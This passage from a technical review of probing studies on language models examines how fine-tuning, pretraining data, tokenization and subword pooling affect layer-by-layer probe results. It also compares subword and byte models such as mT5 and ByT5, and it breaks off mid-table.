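Few studies vary the pretraining corpus and also report a score for every layer. Zhang and colleagues and Liu, Wang and colleagues mixed the layers, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues used one fixed layer, and Sinha and colleagues used the last layer for the sentence tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues did probe each layer of the normal and shuffled models for dependencies of different lengths. The speech study by de Heer Kloots and colleagues followed layers during training but mainly compared objectives.

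It is therefore largely unknown whether more text makes a property appear in earlier layers, or whether a change of domain affects some layers more than others. The public MiniBERTas would allow a first test of the effect of more text. A researcher could probe every layer of the nine 12-layer models, which were pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion words, and compare the layer profiles of the three models trained on each amount of text before comparing across amounts.

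### How fine-tuning changes the layers

Fine-tuning usually changes the upper layers most. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. They then trained linear probes to detect swapped neighbouring words. After fine-tuning on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or not, probe accuracy in BERT rose by an average of 0.1 points in layers 0 to 6 and 4.7 points in layers 7 to 12. After fine-tuning on movie reviews, it fell by 1.0 points in the lower layers and 4.6 points in the upper layers.

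Those figures are for the vector of the marker token at the start of the input. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged all the word vectors instead, the gain shrank from 4.7 points to 1.5 in BERT's upper layers and from 5.4 to 1.7 in RoBERTa. Fine-tuning probably moved existing information about word order into the marker's vector, which the new task uses, more than it added new information.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT base on datasets of different sizes and on smaller samples from them in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. The table shows the pretrained model's accuracy on swapped words, followed by the change in points after fine-tuning. MNLI is an inference dataset, and QQP is about whether two questions mean the same thing.

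| Fine-tuning data | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 53.6 | 75.9 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| MNLI, all 393,000 examples | −2.0 | −7.9 | −17.3 | −19.5 |
| MNLI, 7,000 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −6.5 | −8.8 |
| MNLI, 1,000 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| QQP, all 364,000 | +1.9 | −12.6 | −27.0 | −29.1 |
| QQP, 7,000 | +0.7 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| QQP, 1,000 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
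| CoLA, all 8,500 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +6.8 | +6.2 |
| CoLA, 1,000 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +5.1 | +4.9 |

With all of QQP, accuracy at the last layer fell to 54.1%, close to chance, but with 1,000 examples it fell by only three points. The effect was similar but smaller on another probing task, detecting whether a noun or verb had been replaced. There, accuracy at the last layer fell by 10.5 points with all of QQP and by 0.2 points with 1,000 examples.

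Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned on equal amounts of data encode similar linguistic knowledge whatever the task. Their CoLA results don't quite fit. When each model is fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, the CoLA model scores about eight points higher than the QQP and MNLI models at the last layer, while repeated probing runs varied by only about one point. The task evidently matters when it is closely related to the probed property.

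Training on a larger dataset also updates the weights more times, so Mehrafarin and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained one model on a single pass through QQP and others on 7,000 or 2,500 examples, repeated until the number of updates was equal. The last-layer scores were 73.3, 73.2 and 75.1 for QQP, and 65.8, 67.3 and 67.4 for MNLI. Most of the effect of dataset size therefore comes from the number of updates, not the variety of examples. Papers that compare fine-tuned models should report the number of updates along with dataset size.

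### Base and instruction-tuned models

Most people now use models trained further to follow instructions. Comparing such a model with its base version is a good way to isolate the effect of the later training, because both start from the same pretrained weights. But little published work seems to probe matched pairs of current models layer by layer.

Comparisons between model families can easily mix the two factors. For example, Lu and colleagues found a gap between an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model and a base Gemma 4 model. Some of that gap could come from instruction tuning, although the models also differ in size, pretraining and design.

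*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) compares the original Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B with versions trained further, including some that receive information about syntactic trees. A structural probe on every layer, trained with the same 3,000 parsed sentences for each version, recovered more syntax after this training, mainly in the lower and upper layers. So later training can change the lower layers. But this method adds syntactic information directly, which ordinary instruction tuning doesn't do.

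The results from BERT suggest that the effect of instruction tuning will depend on the number of updates and on what the new training rewards, but they aren't enough to predict how large the effect will be in a model with billions of weights. A researcher comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version should first give both the same plain sentences. Repeating the test in the conversation format that the instruction-tuned model normally receives would show whether a difference comes from the weights or from the unfamiliar input.

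### When the model has already seen the test sentences

A probe's test sentences can appear in the model's pretraining data even if the probe was not trained on them. For example, Conneau and colleagues took the sentences for their ten tasks from the Toronto Book Corpus, which is also part of BERT's pretraining text. A model trained on a sentence many times may represent the sentence's words and their context more clearly, which could make the labels easier to predict. Another model might score lower only because its developers used different books.

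This problem also affects studies of the amount of text, since a larger corpus is more likely to contain the test sentences or similar ones. Several edge-probing tasks use OntoNotes, which includes news and web text. The pretraining data of the 30-billion-word RoBERTa also included news and web text, while that of the MiniBERTas included only books and Wikipedia.

If the pretraining corpus is public, a researcher can search it for the exact test sentences, or for long sequences of words from them in case the formatting differs. N-gram coverage, the share of a sentence's short word sequences that occur in the corpus, measures more general similarity. For example, "Guests book rooms in Sandhamn" contains five single words and four pairs. If a corpus contains every word except "Sandhamn", and only the pairs "book rooms" and "rooms in", its coverage is six out of nine, or 67%. High coverage doesn't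 mean that the corpus contains the whole sentence, so it can't replace the search for copies.

Many developers don't publish their pretraining text, so the best option is then to label sentences written after the models' training data was collected and compare the models on both these and the usual test set. If model A scores 96% on the usual test set and 93% on the new sentences, while model B scores 93% on both, A's lead on the usual test set may come from having those sentences in its pretraining data. If both models instead score three points lower on the new sentences, those sentences are probably just harder, and A's lead is more likely to be real.

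## Extracting comparable representations from models with different vocabularies

Part-of-speech labels are assigned to words, but transformers compute vectors for tokens. A word may have one vector in one model and several in another, and how a researcher combines them can change which model scores higher.

The Hungarian verb "elvégezhetitek" means roughly "you can finish it", said to several people. It has four meaningful parts, el-végez-het-itek. According to the blog post *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary*, multilingual BERT's tokenizer cuts it into six pieces: El, vé, ge, zhet, ite and k. Only the first matches a meaningful part. In ByT5, a multilingual model whose tokens are single bytes, the word's 14 letters take 15 tokens, because "é" needs two bytes. A large vocabulary built only from Hungarian text might have a single entry for the whole word.

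### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding, the most widely used method, starts with single characters or bytes. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in a body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new entry and joins that pair everywhere in the text. It then counts again, and stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. (BERT's method, WordPiece, is similar but picks the pairs by a different rule.)

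Suppose the text contains "book" 12 times, "room" 6 times, "rooms" 4 times, "look" 3 times and "roof" once. The vocabulary starts with the eight letters in these words. The program first joins "o" and "o", which occur together 26 times, into "oo". It then adds "ook", "book", "roo", "room" and "rooms".

| Entries | Newest entry | Pieces of "rooms" | Tokens per word in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | r, o, o, m, s | 4.15 |
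| 9 | oo | r, oo, m, s | 3.15 |
| 12 | roo | roo, m, s | 1.69 |
| 13 | room | room, s | 1.31 |
| 14 | rooms | rooms | 1.15 |

With 13 vocabulary entries, the pieces happen to match the word's two meaningful parts, "room" and the plural ending. With 12, they don't, because the program joins pieces by frequency alone and has not yet joined "roo" and "m". With 14, the plural ending no longer has its own piece.

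Real vocabularies show the same effect of size. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) built vocabularies mainly from Arabic and English text. Increasing the vocabulary size from 32,000 to 128,000 entries lowered tokens per word from 1.53 to 1.32 in English and from 1.37 to 1.10 in Arabic. Models trained with the larger vocabularies weren't consistently more accurate on Arabic tests, so fewer tokens per word doesn't by itself mean a better model.

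In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) studied two multilingual models, each with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary has about 118,000 entries, and XLM-RoBERTa's has 250,000.

| Language | Multilingual BERT, tokens per word | Words split | XLM-RoBERTa, tokens per word | Words split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 | 14.3% | 1.25 | 16.9% |
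| German | 1.64 | 30.6% | 1.57 | 29.7% |
| Arabic | 1.95 | 48.9% | 1.49 | 35.0% |
| Finnish | 2.32 | 67.3% | 1.86 | 53.0% |
| Chinese | 1.58 | 53.5% | 2.13 | 88.5% |

A vocabulary's size matters, and so does the text it was built from. Multilingual BERT uses an average of 1.95 tokens per Arabic word, more than AlOtaibi and colleagues' model uses with its 32,000-entry vocabulary, although the two averages come from different texts. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary covers 104 languages, and *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* counts only 4,873 entries in Arabic script.

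Chinese has more tokens per word in XLM-RoBERTa despite the model's larger vocabulary. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer puts a start symbol before each word. For 87% of Chinese words, this symbol becomes a separate token, so the first token contains no part of the word.

The number of tokens per word also depends on what counts as a word. Universal Dependencies treats Japanese inflections as separate words but leaves Korean ones attached, which raises the Korean count.

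### Turning several vectors into one

The simplest solution is to keep one vector, usually that of the first or last piece. Devlin and colleagues used the first piece when they tested BERT on named entities. Another option is to average the vectors of all $k$ pieces:

$$h_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i$$

Learned pooling gives each piece its own weight, much as a learned mix of layers weights each layer. A small network, trained together with the probe, computes the piece weights from the vectors.

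Ács and colleagues compared nine methods on predicting part of speech in nine languages and on 14 tasks about inflection, such as predicting the case of a Finnish noun. They froze the models and trained a small network on layer 6 as the probe. The table shows the accuracy of four methods, in percent. The last two rows are simple means of the published scores.

| Task | Model | First piece | Last piece | Average | Learned |
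|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | Multilingual BERT | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Finnish noun case | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| Czech adjective gender | Multilingual BERT | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| Czech adjective gender | XLM-RoBERTa | 41.6 | 73.5 | 63.2 | 73.0 |
| English verb form | Multilingual BERT | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| English verb form | XLM-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
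| Arabic noun case | Multilingual BERT | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Arabic noun case | XLM-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 74.5 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Chinese part of speech | Multilingual BERT | 95.3 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| Chinese part of speech | XLM-RoBERTa | 92.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.9 |
| All 14 inflection tasks | Multilingual BERT | 72.0 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| All 14 inflection tasks | XLM-RoBERTa | 74.7 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 88.2 |

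The choice of subword piece can affect probing results more than the choice of model. On Finnish case, using the last piece instead of the first raises multilingual BERT's score by 58 points, while the two models are never more than 17 points apart.

Using the first or last piece of a word also changes the comparison between the models. Over the 14 inflection tasks, XLM-RoBERTa leads by 2.8 points with the first piece and by 0.3 with the last. On Chinese part of speech, multilingual BERT leads by 2.7 points with the first piece, but the two are tied with the last. XLM-RoBERTa's bare start symbols are the likely reason. Each inflection task has only 200 test sentences, so differences of a few points on a single task may be noise.

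Learned pooling did best on inflection overall, but it makes the probe larger. The network that computes the pooling weights raised the number of trained parameters from about 40,000 to 77,000. A more elaborate version, which combines the pieces with a small recurrent network, had 330,000 parameters. It did well on part of speech but worse than the simpler version on inflection.

Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, compared representing a word by its last piece with averaging all its pieces, on 43 inflection tasks in 17 languages. In mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries, the last piece scored 82.6% and the average 75.3%. In ByT5, the scores were 82.9% and 76.4%. The drop from averaging was about the same in both models, although one might expect a larger drop in ByT5, where the ending of a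 long word is only a few of its many bytes. Both drops were much larger than those Ács and colleagues found, which were 2.2 points in multilingual BERT and 0.7 in XLM-RoBERTa.

For word meaning, averaging seems to work better. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) tested how well the similarity between two words' vectors matches their similarity in WordNet, a dictionary that organizes words by meaning. For pairs of single-meaning nouns that were both split, BERT's rank correlation was 0.43 with the average and 0.26 with only the longest piece. They didn't test the last piece, but they cite Bommasani and colleagues (2020), who did and also found that averaging worked best for word similarity.

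### Why the last piece often works best

Finnish, Czech and German mark most inflection at the end of a word, so the last piece often contains the ending. Ács and colleagues found that learned pooling gave the last piece the highest weight in more than 80% of words.

A language that marks inflection at the beginning of words could give a different result. In Swahili, *kitabu* means "book" and *vitabu* means "books", so the last piece may be identical in both. If so, its vector can encode whether the word is singular or plural only if attention has brought that information from an earlier piece. Ács and colleagues had no probing data for a language that relies heavily on prefixes, and they suggest trying Swahili and Indonesian.

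Arabic case is an exception in their results. Modern Arabic often drops case endings, and they suggest the first piece may do better because it is closest to the preceding word, which may be a preposition that determines the case.

Another reason to use the last piece in a next-token model is that only its vector can include information from the whole word. The vector for "Sand" in "Sandhamn" can't include information from "ham" or "n", which come later, so it would be the same in any other word that begins with the piece "Sand" in that position. An average also includes vectors computed before the word was complete. In BERT, every piece can attend to all the others, though this takes at least one layer.

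The method therefore affects layer profiles too. Ács and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between probes on the first and last piece was largest in the lower layers, where probes on the last piece were up to eight times as accurate on Finnish case. A profile based on the first piece would show case emerging late, possibly only because information about the ending takes several layers to reach the start of the word.

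### How many layers it takes to assemble a word

Even the last piece doesn't represent the whole word straight away. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that have their own vocabulary entry and forced the tokenizer to split them. They then measured how similar the last piece's vector, near the end of the network, was to the vector of the unsplit word.

Some splits worked much better than others. Llama 2 7B treated "ad" plus "vanced" much like "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" its predictions suggested that it was treating "d" as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones, copied the last piece's vector at one layer from the successful run into the failed one, and ran the remaining layers. If the result resembled the word from the successful split, the copied vector must already have contained most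 of what identifies that word.

For words split into two pieces, copying the vector after the third layer closed at least 80% of the gap. For words split into six pieces, this took seven layers. Attention in the second layer carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the small network in the same layer combines the two.

All twelve models tested showed the same two steps, but at different depths. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens by rotating vectors, as Llama does, needed one to five layers. Models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. If a property peaks a few layers later in one model than in another, the first model may have used the extra layers to assemble words. The evidence comes from artificial splits, so words that a tokenizer always splits could behave differently.

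These results are also a reason not to force two models to use the same pieces. Garí Soler and colleagues gave BERT the pieces from FLOTA, a tokenizer whose splits follow word parts more closely. For pairs of split nouns with a single meaning, the rank correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.34. They attribute the drop partly to FLOTA sometimes omitting parts of words, and partly to BERT not having been pretrained with those splits.

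### What the lowest layer contains

The embedding table holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, so a vocabulary of 30,000 entries with vectors of 768 numbers needs $30{,}000 \times 768 \approx 23$ million weights. The table below adds other vocabularies with vectors of the same length. The last column assumes 12 layers with about 85 million weights in total, as in BERT base.

| Vocabulary | Entries | Weights in the table | Share of all weights |
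|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 256 | 0.2 million | 0.2% |
| About the size of BERT's | 30,000 | 23 million | 21% |
| Multilingual BERT | 119,547 | 92 million | 52% |
| About the size of XLM-RoBERTa's | 250,000 | 192 million | 69% |

A large embedding table can store information about whole words before any layer has run. If "rooms" has its own entry, pretraining adjusts the 768 numbers in that entry every time the word occurs, and they can come to indicate that it is a plural noun. If the tokenizer splits the word into "room" and "s", the last piece's vector at layer 0 is the same for every word that ends in a separate "s". In a byte model, the last vector at layer 0 identifies only the final byte, which may be why Dang and colleagues found less morphological information in ByT5's embedding layer than in mT5's.

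Combining the vectors of a word's pieces doesn't fully replace a vector for the whole word. Li and Subramani tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" using only vectors from the embedding table. In all the models they tested, the expected word ranked much higher with whole-word vectors than with averages of piece vectors.

They also probed the embedding layer for English inflection. The accuracy on random labels below is the difference between their accuracy and selectivity scores.

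| Model | Vector width | Accuracy | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 768 | 0.934 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.939 | 0.592 | 0.347 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.929 | 0.640 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.041 |

A probe can therefore identify inflection with over 90% accuracy before the model has used any context. On Llama's vectors, the probe does almost as well with random labels, so its high accuracy may largely come from recognizing individual words. Llama has a larger vocabulary than the other models, but its vectors are also wider, which gives the probe more weights. Width probably explains at least part of the difference, because selectivity also falls from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, which share a vocabulary.

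### Casing, unknown text and dropped words

Some models convert all text to lowercase, as the OpenAI transformer in the comparison by Liu and colleagues did. Others keep capitals and may split "Book" and "book" differently. Garí Soler and colleagues lowercased all the words in their similarity test, even for XLNet, which distinguishes capitals. This is reasonable for common nouns, but it would remove the capital letter that helps identify "Sandhamn" as a name. When probing for part of speech, it is better to give each model its normal input and also report scores for words that are already lowercase in the original text.

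When BERT's tokenizer can't build a word from its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with a single unknown token, so all such words share one vector at layer 0. This is rare in English but can happen with emoji or unusual scripts. Byte-based tokenizers avoid the problem because they can represent any text. Counting the unknown tokens for each model shows whether the problem matters.

Token boundaries can also differ from the word boundaries in the labelled data. Universal Dependencies divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", but GPT-2's tokenizer produces "don" and "'t". The token "don" overlaps both labelled words, so neither word matches a whole number of tokens. If researchers drop such words separately for each model, they test the models on different words. They should keep only the words that align with tokens in every model and report how many they dropped.

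Ács and colleagues avoided the problem by tokenizing each word separately. A tokenizer like GPT-2's has different entries for "rooms" with and without a preceding space, so leaving out the space would give the model input it rarely encountered in pretraining.

### When the probe relies on length or frequency

Whether a tokenizer splits a word can itself reveal the word's label. Suppose a test set is half proper nouns and half common nouns, and a tokenizer splits 60% of the proper nouns but only 10% of the common ones. A probe that detects only whether a word was split would be right 75% of the time. With a vocabulary large enough to leave every word whole, the same probe would score 50%. The model with the smaller vocabulary could then score higher without representing the difference between the two kinds of noun any better.

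Frequency causes a similar problem, since rare words are more likely to be split. In the data of Garí Soler and colleagues, single-meaning nouns typically occurred about 5,600 times per billion words if neither word in the pair was split, and about 35 times if both were. Li and Subramani found that probes were most accurate on frequent words and inflections, while rare ones accounted for most of the errors. A lower score on split words may therefore reflect their rarity.

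To separate the effect of splitting from that of frequency, Garí Soler and colleagues also compared words from a narrow frequency range. For nouns with one meaning, BERT's rank correlation was still lower when both words were split (0.44) than when neither was (0.52). For nouns with several meanings, the correlations differed little (0.41 and 0.39). Splitting therefore seems to have an effect that frequency doesn't explain, but not for every kind of word.

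### What to report

A paper that compares models with different vocabularies should report the average number of tokens per word for each label and each model. If proper nouns average 2.5 tokens and verbs 1.1, a probe could use the token count to tell them apart. Training a classifier on only the token count, the word's length in characters and its frequency shows how well these features predict the label.

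Scores for split and unsplit words should be reported separately. Suppose two models both score 98% on unsplit words and 90% on split ones, but one tokenizer splits 14% of words and the other 40%. Their overall scores would be 96.9% and 94.8%, a gap of two points that comes entirely from the share of split words. Because each tokenizer splits different words, the fairest comparison is first on words that both leave whole, then on words that both split. Garí Soler and colleagues found that scores for split and unsplit words usually peak at different layers, so the two groups should also have separate layer profiles.

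Each model also needs an embedding-layer baseline, the score of the same probe at layer 0 with the same way of combining pieces. If one model rises from 93% to 97% and another from 60% to 97%, the first already had most of the information in its embedding table, while the second assembled it in its layers. The paper should also repeat the comparison with at least one other way of combining pieces. Taking the last piece and averaging all the pieces are a good pair, since neither adds weights to the probe. If the models' ranking changes between the two, it is weak evidence about the models themselves.

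## What changes when the vocabulary changes

Even when a researcher handles split words carefully, two models with different vocabularies may get different scores. The vocabulary may have changed how much information the vectors contain, or the layer at which a probe can read it. Or it may have changed only the measurement, for instance because a probe can infer the label from the number of tokens in a word.

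### Subwords and bytes in 17 languages

Dang and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy from mT5's subwords (82.57%) as from ByT5's bytes (82.86%) when they represented each word by its last subword or byte. For each of 43 tasks, they trained a small neural network as the probe on 2,000 examples to predict the number, gender, case or tense of one word, and tested it on 200 examples. The main scores come from each model's last layer.

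A linear probe gave similar averages, 80.37% and 80.61%, and fastText's static vectors averaged 77.52%. But mT5 and ByT5 differed widely in some languages. mT5 led by 94.78% to 83.69% in Turkish, and ByT5 led by 87.50% to 67.83% in Hindi. Dang and colleagues conclude that the two ways of splitting text are about equally good for morphology overall, but that the better one depends on the language.

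The Turkish gap comes mostly from case, on which mT5 scored 95.57% and ByT5 72.88%. This difference is too large to be noise from a test set of 200 examples, although each experiment was run only once.

The Hindi gap is less convincing. mT5 was four to five points ahead of ByT5 on number and gender, and fell behind overall only because it scored 13% on case, a task with two classes. A probe that learned nothing should score around 50%. Swapping the probe's two answers would give 87%, which is better than ByT5's 81.58%. So mT5's vectors probably distinguish the two cases, and something went wrong in the experiment, such as a mix-up of the labels.

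mT5's 8.46% on Russian gender and ByT5's 9.59% on Russian tense are also far below chance, since both tasks have three classes. The table shows averages of the published scores for individual tasks, with and without these three.

| Property | mT5, all tasks | ByT5, all tasks | mT5, without the three | ByT5, without the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 93.8 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| Gender | 76.9 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
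| Tense | 80.2 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 82.6 |
| Case | 71.5 | 70.6 | 78.8 | 69.3 |
| All | 82.6 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 84.1 |

ByT5's task scores average 82.3%, not the reported 82.9%, which puts it slightly behind mT5. Without the three tasks, ByT5 loses its advantage on gender, leads on tense instead of trailing, and is almost ten points behind mT5 on case. Even these figures are doubtful, because on French tense, which has four classes, mT5 scored 21% while static fastText vectors scored 91%. The study needs to be rerun before it can support the conclusion that Hindi suits byte models and Turkish suits subword models.

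The layer results are easier to believe because the pattern holds across many tasks. In both models, accuracy in many languages rose toward the middle layers and fell slightly in the late ones. But mT5 already did fairly well at the embedding layer, while ByT5 improved considerably just after it. Dang and colleagues conclude that morphology becomes readable in earlier layers in mT5 than in ByT5.

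They also fitted a regression to explain why some languages scored higher. Accuracy rose with a language's share of the pretraining text and with the irregularity of its word forms, and irregular languages gained more from extra text. They suggest that irregular forms are frequent and therefore easier to memorize. The regression covered only 17 languages and the two effects were strongly correlated, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

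### What else differs between mT5 and ByT5

Dang and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in tokenization, although they mention ByT5's deeper encoder. In *ByT5*, the paper that introduced the model, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) list several more differences. They gave the two models the same total number of weights. A byte model has almost no embedding table, so they put the freed weights into its layers.

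| | mT5 base | ByT5 base |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 582 million | 582 million |
| Share of weights tied to the vocabulary | 66% | 0.1% |
| Encoder layers | 12 | 18 |
| Decoder layers | 12 | 6 |
| Width of vectors | 768 | 1,536 |
| Average length of a masked stretch | 3 tokens | 20 bytes |

ByT5's layers therefore contain about 580 million weights and mT5's about 200 million. ByT5's vectors are also twice as wide, so a probe on them has more weights. But ByT5 trained on about a quarter as much text, because both models trained on the same number of tokens and an mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average. Similar probing scores could mean that these advantages and disadvantages cancelled out.

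Xue and colleagues tested some of the differences on the large versions by fine-tuning rather than probing. A ByT5 with mT5's width did about as well as the wider one, scoring 1.4 points lower on an inference task and 0.1 higher on question answering. The split of layers between encoder and decoder mattered more. Giving this narrower ByT5 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, instead of 24 of each, raised its scores by 2.9 points on inference and 4.8 on question answering. The same change raised mT5's scores by only 0.4 and 1.8. Xue and colleagues suspect that a byte model's encoder has to make up for the missing embedding table by learning in its layers which strings of bytes form which words.

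This makes a fair comparison hard to define. Giving both models the same layers would better isolate the effect of the vocabulary, but that design would suit the byte model badly.

The probes also missed a large difference in how well the two models produce inflected forms. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned both models on this task in 90 languages, for example to produce "ate" from "eat" and an instruction to use the past tense. ByT5 base got 89.3% right and mT5 base 70.9%. Even the largest mT5, with 12.9 billion weights, scored 78.0%, ten points below the smallest ByT5. A probe only has to recognize that "ate" is in the past tense, while this task requires spelling the word. Similar probing scores on morphology are therefore a poor guide to how well two models produce word forms.

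### Models that get only part of each word

Alajrami, Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Input Token Characters in Language Models*, changed the vocabulary without changing the number of tokens. They treated each word as one token, cut every word down to some of its letters, and trained BERT base models on books and Wikipedia text shortened this way. Keeping only the first letter of each word turns "Guests book rooms in Sandhamn" into "g b r i s", and keeping only the last letter turns it into "s k s n n".

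Replacing each word with its first letter shrinks the vocabulary from 50,010 entries to 36, which are the letters of the alphabet plus ten punctuation marks and special tokens. All words that start with "b", for example, now share one entry and one vector in the embedding table. The model's layers stay the same.

The table shows probing accuracy at the best layer and the average GLUE score after fine-tuning. Always choosing the most common answer gives 50% accuracy on tense, subject number and swapped words, and 5% on top constituents.

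| Letters kept | Vocabulary | Tense | Subject number | Top constituents | Swapped words | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,010 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 81.0 |
| First | 36 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Last | 36 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| First two | 686 | 65.2 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Last two | 686 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 74.9 | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| First three | 17,586 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
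| Last three | 17,586 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 72.7 |
| First, middle and last | 17,586 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 76.6 |
| Consonants | 50,010 | 87.1 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 78.7 |

The models that get only first letters or only last letters have equally large vocabularies but differ by 20.7 points on tense, so the difference must come from what the vocabulary entries distinguish. English marks tense and number mainly at the end of a word, so "walk" and "walked" have different last letters but the same first letter. A model that gets only first letters has to infer tense from the first letters of the surrounding words, which offer little help.

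After fine-tuning on GLUE, the ranking reverses, and the models with first letters do slightly better than those with last letters. GLUE tasks depend more on which words a text contains, and the start of a word probably identifies it better than the ending. Which small vocabulary is better therefore depends on the task.

Accuracy on the swapped-words and top-constituents tasks depends more on vocabulary size. For swapped words, it is under 58% with 36 entries, under 70% with 686 and at least 80% with 17,586, whichever end of the word the model is given. Detecting that two neighbouring words are in the wrong order requires fairly precise information about which words they are.

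The model given only each word's first, middle and last letters beat the full-word model on subject number and top constituents, although it has less information about most words. More informative input evidently doesn't always make a property easier to probe. This may be partly because the full-word vocabulary includes only the 50,000 most frequent words, while the three-letter codes cover rare words too.

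Alajrami and colleagues chose the best layer using the test set, so the scores are slightly too high. The scores also can't show whether a smaller vocabulary moved any property to a different layer.

### How token vectors come to contain spelling

A subword model receives the token "rooms" as an entry number in the vocabulary, which doesn't indicate the token's five letters, but the model's embedding table still contains some information about spelling. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, cite two 2022 studies of this. Itzhak and Levy partly reconstructed the spelling of words from embedding tables. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to detect whether a token contains a given letter, and the probes worked better on larger models.

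Sato and Sasano repeated the second experiment with a stricter control. A long token is more likely than a short one to contain an "e", so a probe can do fairly well by estimating length. They therefore matched the length distributions of tokens with and without each letter. This lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J, from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 69.1% to 67.1% for BERT base. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the accuracy above chance remained.

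To find out where the information comes from, they trained small next-token models on altered text, some with byte-pair encoding and some with whole words as tokens. In one version of the text, they replaced each vocabulary entry with its own random string everywhere it appeared. This preserves grammar and meaning but removes any connection between a word's spelling and its meaning. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which leaves nothing to learn about spelling.

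| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| One fixed random string per entry | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| New random letters every time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The 58.2% is surprising because the text was random, so the information must come from the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding joins some pairs of letters before others. If it joins "b" and "c" early, a token ending in "b" will rarely come right before one starting with "c", because the tokenizer would usually have joined those two letters. The model learns which tokens follow each other, which indirectly reveals their letters.

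Sato and Sasano confirmed this with an artificial tokenizer whose vocabulary consists of all strings of one to three letters. The probe reached 62.4% accuracy on random text. When they replaced the tokens with random ones of the same length to remove the traces of the joining rules, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

English spelling is another source of information about a token's letters. In one experiment, normal text was cut into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe was right 50.1% of the time for pieces at the start of a word and 80.3% of the time for later pieces. English allows only certain letters after "ent", so a piece gives clues to the letters of the next one.

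Meaning and grammar also contribute, since words with related spellings often have related meanings or the same ending. Removing grammatical endings from the training text lowered accuracy by three to four points. (The paper describes these models once as using whole words and once as using byte-pair encoding, which have different baselines, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

Two models can therefore differ in how much spelling information their vectors contain just because their tokenizers join letters in a different order. Accuracy also varied with token length, from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for those of seven or more. A larger vocabulary has more long tokens, so its average accuracy would be lower even if the model had learned tokens of each length as well as a model with a smaller vocabulary. All of these results concern the embedding table, so they don't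 show what happens to spelling information in later layers.

### Rhymes, syllables and token counts

In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) studied how models represent the sounds of words at several levels. In one task, a linear probe uses the last token's vector to predict whether two words rhyme. They used 200 rhyming pairs with different spellings, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 that don't rhyme.

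They also changed how a trained model receives the words, without changing its weights. Slashes between the letters, as in "b/o/y", force the tokenizer to treat each letter separately. The table shows accuracy at the embedding layer and at the best of six depths.

| Model | Normal, embedding layer | Normal, best | Slashes, embedding layer | Slashes, best | Depth of both best scores |
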